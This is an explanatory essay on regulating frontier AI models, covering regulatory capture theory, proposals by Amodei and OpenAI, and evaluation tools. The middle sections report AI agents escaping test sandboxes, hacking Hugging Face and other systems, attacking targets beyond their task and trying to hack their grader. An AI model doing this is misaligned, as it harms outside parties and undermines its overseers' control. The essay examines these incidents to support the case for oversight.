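# Regulating frontier AI models: the case for public oversight and the risk of regulatory capture

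## Frontier models, their regulators and the idea of regulatory capture

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models, and their developers are the companies that train them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Frontier AI regulation is the set of laws, standards and government testing programmes that cover these models. Regulatory capture occurs when a regulated industry, by its own efforts, turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. This older idea comes from the study of railways, airlines and banks. It is relevant to frontier AI regulation because governments know less about the models than the developers do, and need the developers' cooperation to learn more.

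A general-purpose model can write software, answer medical questions and review a contract without a separate version for each job. The list of models considered "frontier" goes out of date within months. In mid-2026, TechTarget's *What Trump's AI executive order means for CIOs* (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro as examples.

Legislators have mostly defined frontier models by the computing power used to train them. Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, regulators presume that a general-purpose model belongs in the strictest class if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. California's legislature set the threshold at 10^26 in its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, and reserved the heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. In an executive order of 2 June 2026,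 President Trump instead told federal agencies to design a classified test of models' cyber capabilities and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026).

Each method has a weakness. Computing power is easy to count, and a developer knows the figure before release, but it is a rough proxy for capability because a well-trained small model can outperform a badly trained large one. A capability test measures what people worry about, but someone has to run it first, and if the test is classified, outsiders cannot check where the threshold was set.

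Few companies make frontier models because it is so expensive to try. A training run uses tens of thousands of specialised chips for months, and the developer pays for the chips, the electricity and the failed experiments before it has anything to sell. Very few researchers have done this work at full scale, and most of them work for a developer. A frontier regulator therefore deals with a handful of rich firms, each with a lot to gain or lose from every rule.

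### The kinds of rule on offer

The lightest option is disclosure. A developer must publish how it manages dangerous capabilities, or report serious incidents to the government, but it needs no permission to release a model. California's act mainly takes this approach. Disclosure is a small burden on both developers and the government, but its weakness is that the public mostly sees what the developer chose to look for.

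Mandatory testing goes further because it requires developers to run evaluations (structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves). The EU's AI Act requires safety testing and incident reporting for the most powerful models, as TAG24's *Trump gives government access to powerful AI models with new executive order* notes. Requiring a company to test its own model is much weaker than giving officials the right to test it.

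Under licensing, a developer may not release a model until a public body approves it. Medicines work this way in the United States, where a company must prove that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it. Trump's order explicitly rejects this option. Gold (2026), in *Trump signs executive order asking for access to new AI models*, quotes its clause against any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety advocacy group, welcomed the order but told reporters that government needs the power to block releases that threaten national security.

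Liability lets developers make their own decisions about a model, and people it harms can sue them for damages. The risk of having to pay gives developers a reason to take care, and no official has to understand the model in advance. But a plaintiff has to show that the model caused the harm, which may be hard, and no company can pay for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth.

Most real proposals combine these options, which differ in how much a regulator has to know. An official can enforce a reporting deadline without understanding the model, but one who grants licences has to judge whether the model is safe.

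### Who can compel a developer and who can only ask

The UK government set up its AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023, under the name AI Safety Institute, to test frontier models and research their risks. It also publishes Inspect, a free software package for running evaluations. Parliament gave it no power at its founding to demand models from developers, and it has worked with them by agreement.

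Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement and standards agency. The Trump administration renamed it from the US AI Safety Institute in 2025, when the US Department of Commerce described it as industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing, responsible for making voluntary agreements with developers and helping industry write voluntary standards. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* records such agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, among others. CAISI's advice is also voluntary, including ten practices from October 2026 for developers whose AI agents escape their controls during training or testing, described in ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

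The centre changed its name again in autumn 2026, after Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" wherever they had used it. It is now officially the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, though CAISI remains the more convenient name. NIST's page for the centre lists its duties, which include evaluating American systems for security risks and guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. Those are odd duties to combine in one small office. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's, and reports that it has no permanent head.

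Trump's June order left this arrangement voluntary. Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. TechTarget points out that a company that sells to the government could find that taking part is an unofficial condition of doing business, even though it has no legal duty to do so.

Of the three bodies, only the EU AI Office has legal backing when a developer refuses to cooperate. It is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and oversees the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, August 2026).

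### Where the idea of capture comes from

Discussions of regulatory capture usually start with the Chicago economist George Stigler, who attacked the assumption that governments regulate to protect the public in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). "As a rule," he wrote, "regulation is acquired by the industry", which then has it designed and run mainly for its own benefit. Stigler is now associated with the phrase "regulatory capture", although he never used it in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

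Stigler's reasoning starts from the state's power to coerce, which no company has. An industry could use that power to get a cash subsidy, but cash attracts newcomers, who take a share. Limits on entry avoid this problem, so Stigler proposed a general hypothesis that every industry with enough political power will try to control who may join it. His best-known example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, the agency that decided which airlines could fly which American routes. From its creation in 1938 to the time he wrote, it had not let in one new trunk airline.

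Stigler argued that voters put up with this because voting on each issue separately would be far too burdensome, so they hand wide discretion to representatives. The economist Mancur Olson had already argued that members of a small group each have a lot at stake and good reason to organise, while a million consumers who each lose a few dollars do not. Frontier AI has a very small group of producers.

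Stigler argued that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market, so the largest firms don't get everything they want. His example was the American oil import quotas of 1959, which gave the smallest refineries quotas worth 11.4% of their daily input and the largest only 3.8%. People who cite him for the view that regulation always favours the largest firms tend to omit this.

Stigler's claim has also softened with time. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises a reassessment by Sam Peltzman, an economist who had extended Stigler's theory. Peltzman accepts that a safety rule may do good on balance and still favour large, established firms. Drug approval is expensive, and such firms can afford it far more easily than small innovators can. The American banking reforms of 2010 were meant to make banks safer, but their compliance costs led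 many smaller banks to close. So a rule that helps established firms may still be worth having, and its benefit to them is weak evidence of why it exists.

### Capture through information

In Stigler's account, firms get their way through political power. Laffont and Tirole (1991), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, showed how firms can also do so by exploiting what others do not know. Their model has three levels: a regulated firm, an agency that supervises it, and Congress, which sets the terms for both. Congress wants the best result for society but cannot observe what happens inside the firm, though the agency sometimes can.

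In Laffont and Tirole's 1988 working paper of the same title, the firm makes a quantity *q* at a cost of (*β* − *e*)*q*. *β* is how inefficient its technology is, either low or high, and *e* is the effort its managers put into cutting costs. Only the firm knows *β* for certain. If the technology is efficient and Congress does not know it, the firm can pass itself off as a high-cost producer, put less effort into cutting costs and keep the difference. This gain is *R*.

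With some probability *p*, the agency finds proof of the true *β*. It cannot forge proof, but it can hide what it finds and tell Congress that it found nothing. A firm with good technology would pay up to *R* for the agency's silence. The payment need not be a bribe, and according to the paper, the hope of a later job in the industry is a far more common reward. Rewarding the agency in such ways is inefficient, so each dollar's worth of benefit to the agency costs the firm 1 + *λ* dollars, and the most the agency can gain by keeping quiet is *R*/(1 + *λ*).

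Congress can match that sum as a reward for honest reporting, or it can make *R* smaller by covering more of the firm's costs, which leaves less to gain from a secret. The second remedy weakens the firm's incentive to be efficient, so the possibility of capture costs the public something even if nobody ever takes a favour. In the same analysis, an interest group has more power when it benefits from keeping Congress uninformed than when it benefits from Congress being well informed.

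In the formal model, the legislature relies on the agency for information, and the agency does its own investigating, with a chance of success, *p*, fixed by its budget. A body such as CAISI is worse placed. Before a model's release, its chance of learning anything depends partly on what the developer agrees to show it, so the firm also has some control over *p*. This disadvantage shrinks after release, since anyone can test a model that is on sale, though usually without the access that the developer's own staff have.

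### Capture without anyone being bought

Both of these theories assume that officials respond to material rewards. The legal scholar James Kwak thought this left out much of what went wrong before the financial crisis of 2007–2009, when American regulators repeatedly loosened rules and many seem to have believed they were serving the public. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, argued that regulators can absorb an industry's outlook just by dealing with it. They trust people they see as part of their own group, defer to people of higher status, and listen to people they know socially.

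He drew partly on laboratory work. In one experiment, researchers labelled some players "stars", supposedly for their scores in a trivia quiz but effectively at random, and those players got better offers from the others in a bargaining game. His most telling evidence is an anecdote from 2010, when staff from the team setting up a new consumer protection bureau visited a large bank. An executive introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors but who actually worked for the bank's own regulator. The person replied, "No, I'm one of you."

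Kwak conceded that in most cases nobody will be able to prove that cultural capture decided an outcome, because an official who shares the industry's view may have been persuaded by its arguments. He also allowed that the industry's view may be a reasonable interpretation of the public interest. The laboratory results show that status and group loyalty can sway people in games with small stakes, but they do not measure how much either influenced banking policy.

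### What it takes to prove capture

By the 2010s, "capture" had become a stock explanation for almost any failure of regulation. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss thought scholars were making the charge far too easily. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), they reserve the word for regulation that an industry deliberately and repeatedly steers away from the public interest and towards its own, and they distinguish two directions in which the industry can steer it.

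In entry-barrier capture, which was Stigler's concern, established firms gain rules that keep rivals out. In corrosive capture, firms get rules weakened, delayed or left unenforced. Carpenter and Moss think most plausible cases of recent decades are corrosive. One tactic they describe is preemption, the use of federal authority to override state law. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal banking agencies used it to free the banks they supervised from state mortgage laws. The distinction matters for AI because someone worried about entry barriers will usually want fewer or lighter rules, while someone worried about corrosion will want firmer ones. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, have since applied the idea of capture to AI.

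Capture also comes in degrees, so proving it does not settle whether to deregulate. Carpenter and Moss call capture weak when industry influence reduces a regulation's benefit but still leaves the public better off than with no regulation, and strong when the public would be better off if the rule were scrapped or replaced entirely.

Their standard of proof has three steps. Anyone who alleges capture should:

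1. give an account of the public interest that is definite enough for evidence or argument to prove it wrong;
2. show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's;
3. show that the industry meant to bring about the move, and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused a real part of it.

Much of the older literature fails at the third step. Stigler held that one should infer a regulation's purpose from its effects. But as the economist Roger Noll objected, every regulation leaves somebody better off, so a search for winners will always find some. Evidence of motive doesn't prove capture either. Historians have put great weight on an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek the abolition of the new railway commission, since it would come to share the railroads' view. Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter shows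 only that Olney expected this, not that it happened.

New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture exceptionally demanding and says that perhaps no case meets it without controversy. Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board comes closest, but even there they find proof of industry action elusive. They accept that so strict a definition will miss some real capture, because they think false alarms are more common. That seems right for a historian judging whether capture occurred, but a legislator designing a new agency can sensibly guard against capture that nobody has yet proved. In AI, the first step in proving capture, establishing which rules the public needs, may be the hardest, because experts disagree about how dangerous frontier models are.

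A company's support for a rule proves little. In a hypothetical case, a health ministry proposes a bill requiring any developer that spends over $100 million on training to pay for an outside test of whether its model could help someone make a pathogen. The test costs $4 million a year. Alder, a large developer that already pays for such tests, endorses the bill.

If the bill passes as the ministry wrote it, Alder gains a little because a rival above the spending line has to catch up on testing. This isn't capture, since nobody has changed the policy. Entry-barrier capture occurs if Alder's lobbyists persuade a committee to delete the spending line, even though nobody thinks small developers' models could help with a pathogen. Birch, a start-up with $20 million in revenue, must then spend a fifth of it on tests with no safety benefit. Corrosive capture occurs if the line stays and Alder supports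 the bill, but its lawyers quietly win an amendment that lets each developer pick its own tester and keep bad results private. Alder could issue the same press release in all three cases, so an investigator would need the successive drafts, the ministry's reasons for the original terms, and a record of who asked for each change to tell them apart.

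## The case for binding public oversight of frontier developers

Carpenter and Moss's test for capture starts with an account of the public interest. For frontier AI, that account usually rests on four claims. AI failures can harm people who have no dealings with the developer, and a developer that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals. Outsiders cannot see the risks for themselves, and a company can take back any promise it makes. If these claims hold, markets and good intentions will produce too little caution, and a legislature has good reason to require more.

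### Harm to people outside the deal

A customer who dislikes a model's risks can stop paying for it, but a stranger whose computers the model breaks into has no such option. Economists call harm to people outside a transaction an externality. Externalities are the standard argument for regulating a factory that pollutes a river, since the factory and its customers benefit while people downstream live with the pollution.

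In late July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken out of an isolated environment, reached the internet and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. It later acknowledged that the system had accessed four other public services, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models got out of third-party test environments and into the real systems of three organisations. Meta admitted that one of its models had hacked another company after a configuration mistake gave it internet access.

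In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the Hugging Face incident hurt nobody and did little damage, but he was worried by the agents' behaviour. They attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the success of the group and tried to hack the system that graded their performance. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The incidents are good evidence that a developer's mistake can do damage to outsiders. The scale of future damage is much less certain, and on that point the case for oversight depends on forecasts like Amodei's.

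### The price of slowing down alone

In November 2026, Anthropic voluntarily postponed pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment (how reliably a model does what its developers intend). Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reported that Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Google had released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

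The public got little in return. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used a forecasting model built by his group, the AI Futures Project, to estimate that the postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, a figure he thinks is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continued, and so did everyone else's. A rule that made every frontier developer wait would require less sacrifice from each, because none would fall behind the others, and it would delay dangerous capabilities for longer.

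Developers could try to agree among themselves to slow down, but lawyers have warned that American competition law may treat such an agreement as a cartel restricting output. Amodei wants the government to consider an exemption for cooperation on safety. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, thinks the companies don't need one, according to InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026).

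Competition can also encourage safety practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible for practices that are easy to copy, but less so for a long delay, which a rival can exploit.

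A national law would also leave foreign competitors free to continue. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at six to twelve months at most, and would protect it with tighter controls on chip exports. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the lead allows, so he wants the United States to pause and negotiate an international agreement. The competition argument supports a domestic rule only while the lead lasts.

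### What outsiders find out, and when

The AI Act requires serious incidents to be reported to the EU AI Office, but OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software packages, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. In June, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government health portal, and the company has not said whether it told the AI Office. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

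This is probably the best-supported step in the argument, since a government went about three months without knowing that an AI agent had entered its system. But the case also shows a weakness in the remedy, because Europe already had a binding duty to report. The institute attributes the lack of a report at least partly to uncertainty about which incidents the duty covers. The Commission also could not fine anyone under these rules until August. A reporting law needs a clear definition of an incident and a penalty for failing to report one.

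The Hugging Face break-in also happened during testing, before OpenAI had released the models involved, so a regulator that examined only released models would not yet have examined them.

### Promises a company can take back

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause development. A statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, later cited this decision when it called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" (The Next Web, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, November 2026).

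There are good reasons for letting companies revise their safety policies. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that if Anthropic gives itself a rigid list of requirements, those that turn out to matter very little can take up 95% of its compliance effort, while the list misses some of the biggest risks. A company can also fix a bad voluntary rule much faster than a legislature can amend a law. But it can drop an inconvenient rule just as quickly, and it decides for itself whether a rule is bad or only inconvenient.

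Anthropic's more recent measures are no firmer. Amodei presents them as experiments and makes no permanent commitment, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. The company had also promised outside evaluators access close to an employee's. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the developers have fallen short of this, partly because even a well-meaning company has trade secrets to protect. Legislatures can also repeal laws, but they have to do it in public, and the regulated company can't make the decision alone.

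### From licences to transparency

The industry's calls for regulation have changed a lot since 2023. In May of that year Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models and be able to revoke licences. Two months later, Markus Anderljung, Joslyn Barnhart and colleagues argued in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) that regulation was needed because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse once a model is in use, and models can spread quickly. They proposed safety standards, registration and reporting, and enforcement powers that might include licensing. Some of them worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft. That July, Amodei (2023) told senators that the most important thing to understand about AI was how fast it was moving.

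By 2025 OpenAI had moved a long way from licensing. *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025) reports that the company was proposing that any federal requirements on AI companies be entirely voluntary. Amodei took a middle position, opposing a Republican plan to stop states from regulating AI for ten years and asking Congress for a transparency standard, according to Quartz's *Anthropic's CEO has a problem with the GOP's push*. Brennan and her co-authors feared that a weak federal standard of this kind would replace stronger state laws.

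Amodei later said that nobody knew enough in 2023 and 2024 to write good rules. Anthropic thought AI might one day help someone make a biological weapon, but it did not know how the danger would appear or how best to test for it. The company expected disclosure to produce evidence that legislators could use to write narrower rules, so it supported transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois.

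### Amodei's three essays of 2026

In the June essay, Amodei argued that the evidence had arrived. His main example was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model so good at finding software vulnerabilities that the company declined to release it publicly. He proposed treating frontier models as the Federal Aviation Administration treats aircraft. Any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power would go to a qualified tester, which could be a government agency or a private body that the government authorises and inspects. The tester would look at four areas of risk:

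- cyberattacks;
- biological weapons;
- loss of control over AI systems;
- automated research that could speed up the other three.

If the results showed an unacceptable risk in one of these areas, the government could block or reverse the model's release. Amodei would limit this power to the four areas and add protections against political favouritism.

The comparison with aircraft is more useful for deciding what powers an AI regulator should have than for deciding how it should test models. Aviation regulators know which failures to test for from decades of accident reports, but the worst AI failures on Amodei's list have not happened. He also expects the comparison to become outdated, saying that the most powerful systems may come to resemble nuclear materials and need stricter controls.

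*We Must Pace the Frontier* followed in September and went beyond testing to address the speed of development. Amodei said he had changed his mind because of the Hugging Face incident and because development had accelerated sharply since about the summer, as AI took on more of the work of building AI. He proposed embedding outside evaluators in each frontier company, setting common limits on unchecked progress among companies in democratic countries, and trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

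He had thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. Studying them for this would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thought the models were capable enough to be worth studying, and that an extra year or two to do so could greatly reduce the risk.

On 30 November he turned these ideas into five principles for legislation, which would apply only to frontier companies:

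1. A developer assesses the risks each time it starts training a new frontier model or using one internally, and publicly discloses serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed third parties test the models, and the government can block a release, a training run or internal use that poses an unacceptable risk.
3. Every frontier developer gives embedded evaluators roughly the access an employee has.
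4. A developer waits before using a much more capable model to improve future frontier models.
5. Regulators stop developers from training or deploying models beyond certain capability levels unless safety and security have improved to match.

The most important change since June is that the second item now covers training and internal use, when the Hugging Face break-in could still have been prevented. The June proposal only let the government block or reverse a release.

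The wait in the fourth item is a response to recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which do the same in turn. Amodei suggests an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. Safety work would be exempt, and developers could keep using their older models. The wait has a larger effect when development is faster. A 90-day wait is a modest delay if a new generation takes a year to build, but it would quadruple the total time if AI had cut building to a month. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day version.

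Lifland likes the idea but doubts it would gain enough time. He estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are medians with wide uncertainty, and they assume that the wait applies to every incremental improvement, which he calls generous. Amodei's wording covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a developer might avoid the wait by making many small upgrades. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, also thinks the proposed waits are too short, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

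Publishing an essay is also easier than supporting a bill. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI said that the one federal bill Anthropic had backed contained none of these ideas.

### A softer proposal, a ban and a new agency

OpenAI reversed its position on 9 September 2026. Lehane wrote in a policy essay that AI-accelerated development "demands more than voluntary commitments", and urged Congress to act before it adjourned in December. According to NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models*, the company asked for common testing standards, independent assessment, tougher cybersecurity and mandatory reporting of serious incidents. It wanted the rules to depend on what a model can do, regardless of its developer's size. It also endorsed four California bills, including some it had lobbied against.

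Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026) points out that the essay named no federal bill and that Congress would still have to set the capability thresholds and define the evaluators' authority. SB 813, one of the Californian bills, creates a process for designating independent evaluators but does not require developers to hire one.

On 21 September, OpenAI published a second essay, about international standards. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026) reports that the company did not intend these as a system of licensing, mandatory pre-release testing or approval. National governments would decide whether to write them into law. The essay opposed fully autonomous self-improvement "unless and until it can be done safely", as quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI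 risks*. But OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* also lists building an automated AI researcher among the company's main goals. These positions are compatible if people stay in charge of the automated researcher, but critics understandably want someone outside the company to check.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar think testing and pacing are far too weak. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, unveiled on 23 September, would permanently ban AI systems that surpass human abilities or could disempower humanity. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had rules in place, after which developers would need federal approval to deploy advanced systems. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could be forced to dissolve. Several employees of leading AI companies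 endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

A ban, like a testing regime, requires someone to decide which systems it covers. Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. Their press release, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, refers only to AI that exceeds human performance across most domains. Under the broader wording, a prosecutor could argue that the ban covers models already on sale. Nobody can safely and directly test whether a system could overthrow a government, so officials would have to infer it from weaker evidence. Enforcing the bill would therefore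 require much of the same science as Amodei's proposal.

Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, are more concerned with who will do the regulating. Programmers use "technical debt" to describe shortcuts in software that make every later change harder. Ramzanali and Lenhart think American technology policy has the same problem because governments keep stretching laws written for other purposes. In June 2026, the Commerce Department invoked export controls against Anthropic, forcing it to withdraw its latest models temporarily, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release. Both restrictions ended within weeks after informal negotiations.

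Some advocates of binding oversight want Congress to create an expert agency responsible for safety testing, transparency, competition and data protection. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested an industry-run standards body instead. The advocates reply that FINRA, the financial industry body on which his proposal is modeled, depends on a public regulator above it.

Rejecting legislation does not keep the government out of AI. Ramzanali and Lenhart's history shows that it has already intervened, without a published standard that a company could meet or a court could review. However, an agency with such a broad remit would take years to build, and they accept that narrower laws for frontier companies may be necessary now.

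### What the public wants

Four in five Americans, and almost 80% of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if this slows development, according to figures Wiblin cites in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. He also cites a finding that 67% think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) put these figures at 64% and 8%.

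The finding on safety rules is more useful because respondents had to weigh the rules against a downside, which they don't have to do when asked only whether AI is moving too fast. But "safety rules" could mean anything from an incident report to a ban, so supporters of very different laws can all claim this majority. A poll also cannot establish whether a particular rule would work.

President Trump is the obstacle to binding oversight in Washington. He told the United Nations in September that his government would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in", and his adviser David Sacks considers fears of existential risk exaggerated. Democrats won at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats in November. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so a bill that Trump opposed would need about 40 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans, even if every Democrat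 voted for it.

### Whether regulators know enough

Amodei accepts much of the long-standing economic argument, associated with Friedrich Hayek, that officials often lack the information to make complicated trade-offs, so their rules end up burdensome and ineffective. He also mentions the Collingridge dilemma, which is that a technology's effects are hard to foresee while it is still easy to control, and by the time they are obvious, the technology is hard to control.

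One reply is that regulators know too little partly because they lack powers. An agency that can't demand incident reports or see a model before release will remain ignorant, however talented its staff. Another is that regulators can hire outside experts, which is why Amodei would allow licensed private testers. A narrow remit also reduces what a regulator must know, since one concerned with four kinds of catastrophe needn't form a view on everything else a model does.

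Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine how dangerous a model may become, Common Dreams reports. They fear that case-by-case approval would let companies continue dangerous work "with a stamp of approval". Zvi Mowshowitz worries that companies will game the rules. Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's law and keeps a separate one for its own use, which he takes as a sign that companies will submit whatever the law requires and do their real thinking elsewhere.

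Lifland would rather cap the computing power that developers may use for AI research. An inspector could check compliance with a cap without judging whether a model is safe, but the cap would slow harmless research as well as dangerous research. He still thinks the government should be able to block a model, because otherwise companies would weigh risks to the public against their own profits.

The objection is therefore strong against the approval of individual models but weak against reporting duties. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the obligations in an earlier OpenAI blueprint, which gave CAISI the leading role in evaluations, had to be introduced in sequence and depended on prerequisites the blueprint left unstated. Oversight also requires money and staff, and on its present budget CAISI could not do the job described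 in any of these proposals. A sensible legislature would begin with reporting, access and security, and expand the power to block models as the tests improve. Whether there is time to do this in stages depends on how fast AI is advancing, which Amodei and his critics disagree about.

### Whether liability is enough

Some opponents of new regulation would leave the problem to the courts. In Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted* (2025), the policy analyst Dean Ball argues that common law already applies to AI and will probably serve well for the next few years. Ramaswamy and two colleagues at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz argue similarly in *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* (2025) that existing law applies to misuse, since someone who commits fraud with an AI system has still committed fraud.

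Liability has the advantage of using the developer's own knowledge, because a company that expects to pay for its mistakes has a reason to look for them. The strength of that reason depends on how much the company expects to pay. Let *p* be the probability of a disaster, *L* the loss it would cause and *A* the most the company could pay. Let *q* be the chance that the victims can identify the company and prove their case. Society's expected loss is *pL*, but the company's expected payment is only *pq* times the smaller of *L* and *A*.

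Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $2 trillion of damage, its developer could pay at most $500 billion, and the victims would have an even chance of winning in court. Society's expected loss is $20 billion, but the developer's expected payment is only $2.5 billion. The developer therefore has no financial reason to spend more than $2.5 billion on prevention, even if each additional dollar would save the public several dollars.

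The gap is narrower for smaller disasters. Scientific American reported in mid-2026 that a funding round had valued Anthropic at close to $1 trillion, which on paper would cover the damage from even the botnet that Amodei fears. But that valuation reflects profits investors hope for and would presumably collapse after a catastrophe. Whatever the size of the disaster, a victim who never learns that an AI agent was responsible cannot sue its developer, so liability depends on the kind of incident reporting that was missing in the RubyGems case.

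Ball's proposal would partly address this point by requiring frontier developers to disclose how they test for and reduce serious risks, so he is not really defending liability on its own. It would also bar states from passing certain kinds of AI law for three years, on the grounds that the country had time to wait and learn. The incidents of summer 2026 made that harder to believe.

Amodei wants both regulation and liability, and says complying with an AI law should not protect a company from being sued. Otherwise, a developer could treat the legal minimum as all the care it needed to take, even against dangers the regulator had missed.

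## The case for governments and developers sharing tests and access

Before an agency can block a dangerous model, it has to find out that the model is dangerous. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argued for founding AISI in 2023 partly on the grounds that governments needed to understand AI better to regulate it effectively. Most of the people who could teach them worked for developers, which also held the models. In Laffont and Tirole's terms, cooperation with developers raises *p*, the agency's chance of learning the truth about the firm.

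This argument matters more for rules that depend on what a model can do than for reporting duties. A rule that applies above some level of capability cannot be applied until someone can measure capability. An agency that blocks models without good measurements will block the wrong ones.

The case for common tools is more practical. *Announcing Inspect Evals* (Allaire, late 2024) described how organisations had been building their own versions of the same tests. They duplicated work, nobody reviewed it, and they ran fewer tests than they wanted to. Two agencies with different versions of a test can also get different scores from the same model and be unable to tell whether the model or the test explains the gap. Free, shared software matters most to a small body such as CAISI, which would otherwise spend much of its budget rebuilding tools the British already have.

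Private testers could share tools among themselves without government involvement, but AISI argues that state evaluators can also use national security information in their tests. A company can't normally read intelligence reports about who is trying to build a weapon, even if it hires a good biologist.

### How an evaluation works in Inspect

AISI released Inspect, its testing software, in May 2024. A test in Inspect has three main components, which are the first three items below. Inspect also provides an isolated environment and keeps a log:

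- The **dataset** is a table of tasks. Each row has an input, usually a question or instruction, and a target, which is the right answer or guidance for marking.
- The **solver** is the procedure for getting an answer out of the model. The simplest solver sends the question and collects the reply, while others tell the model to criticise its first answer or let it use tools such as a web browser.
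- The **scorer** compares the answer with the target. Matching text is enough for a one-word answer, but an AI model can mark longer ones.
- The **isolated environment**, or sandbox, is a separate computing space where the model can run code without touching the tester's own systems.
- The **log** is a record of what the model did on each task.

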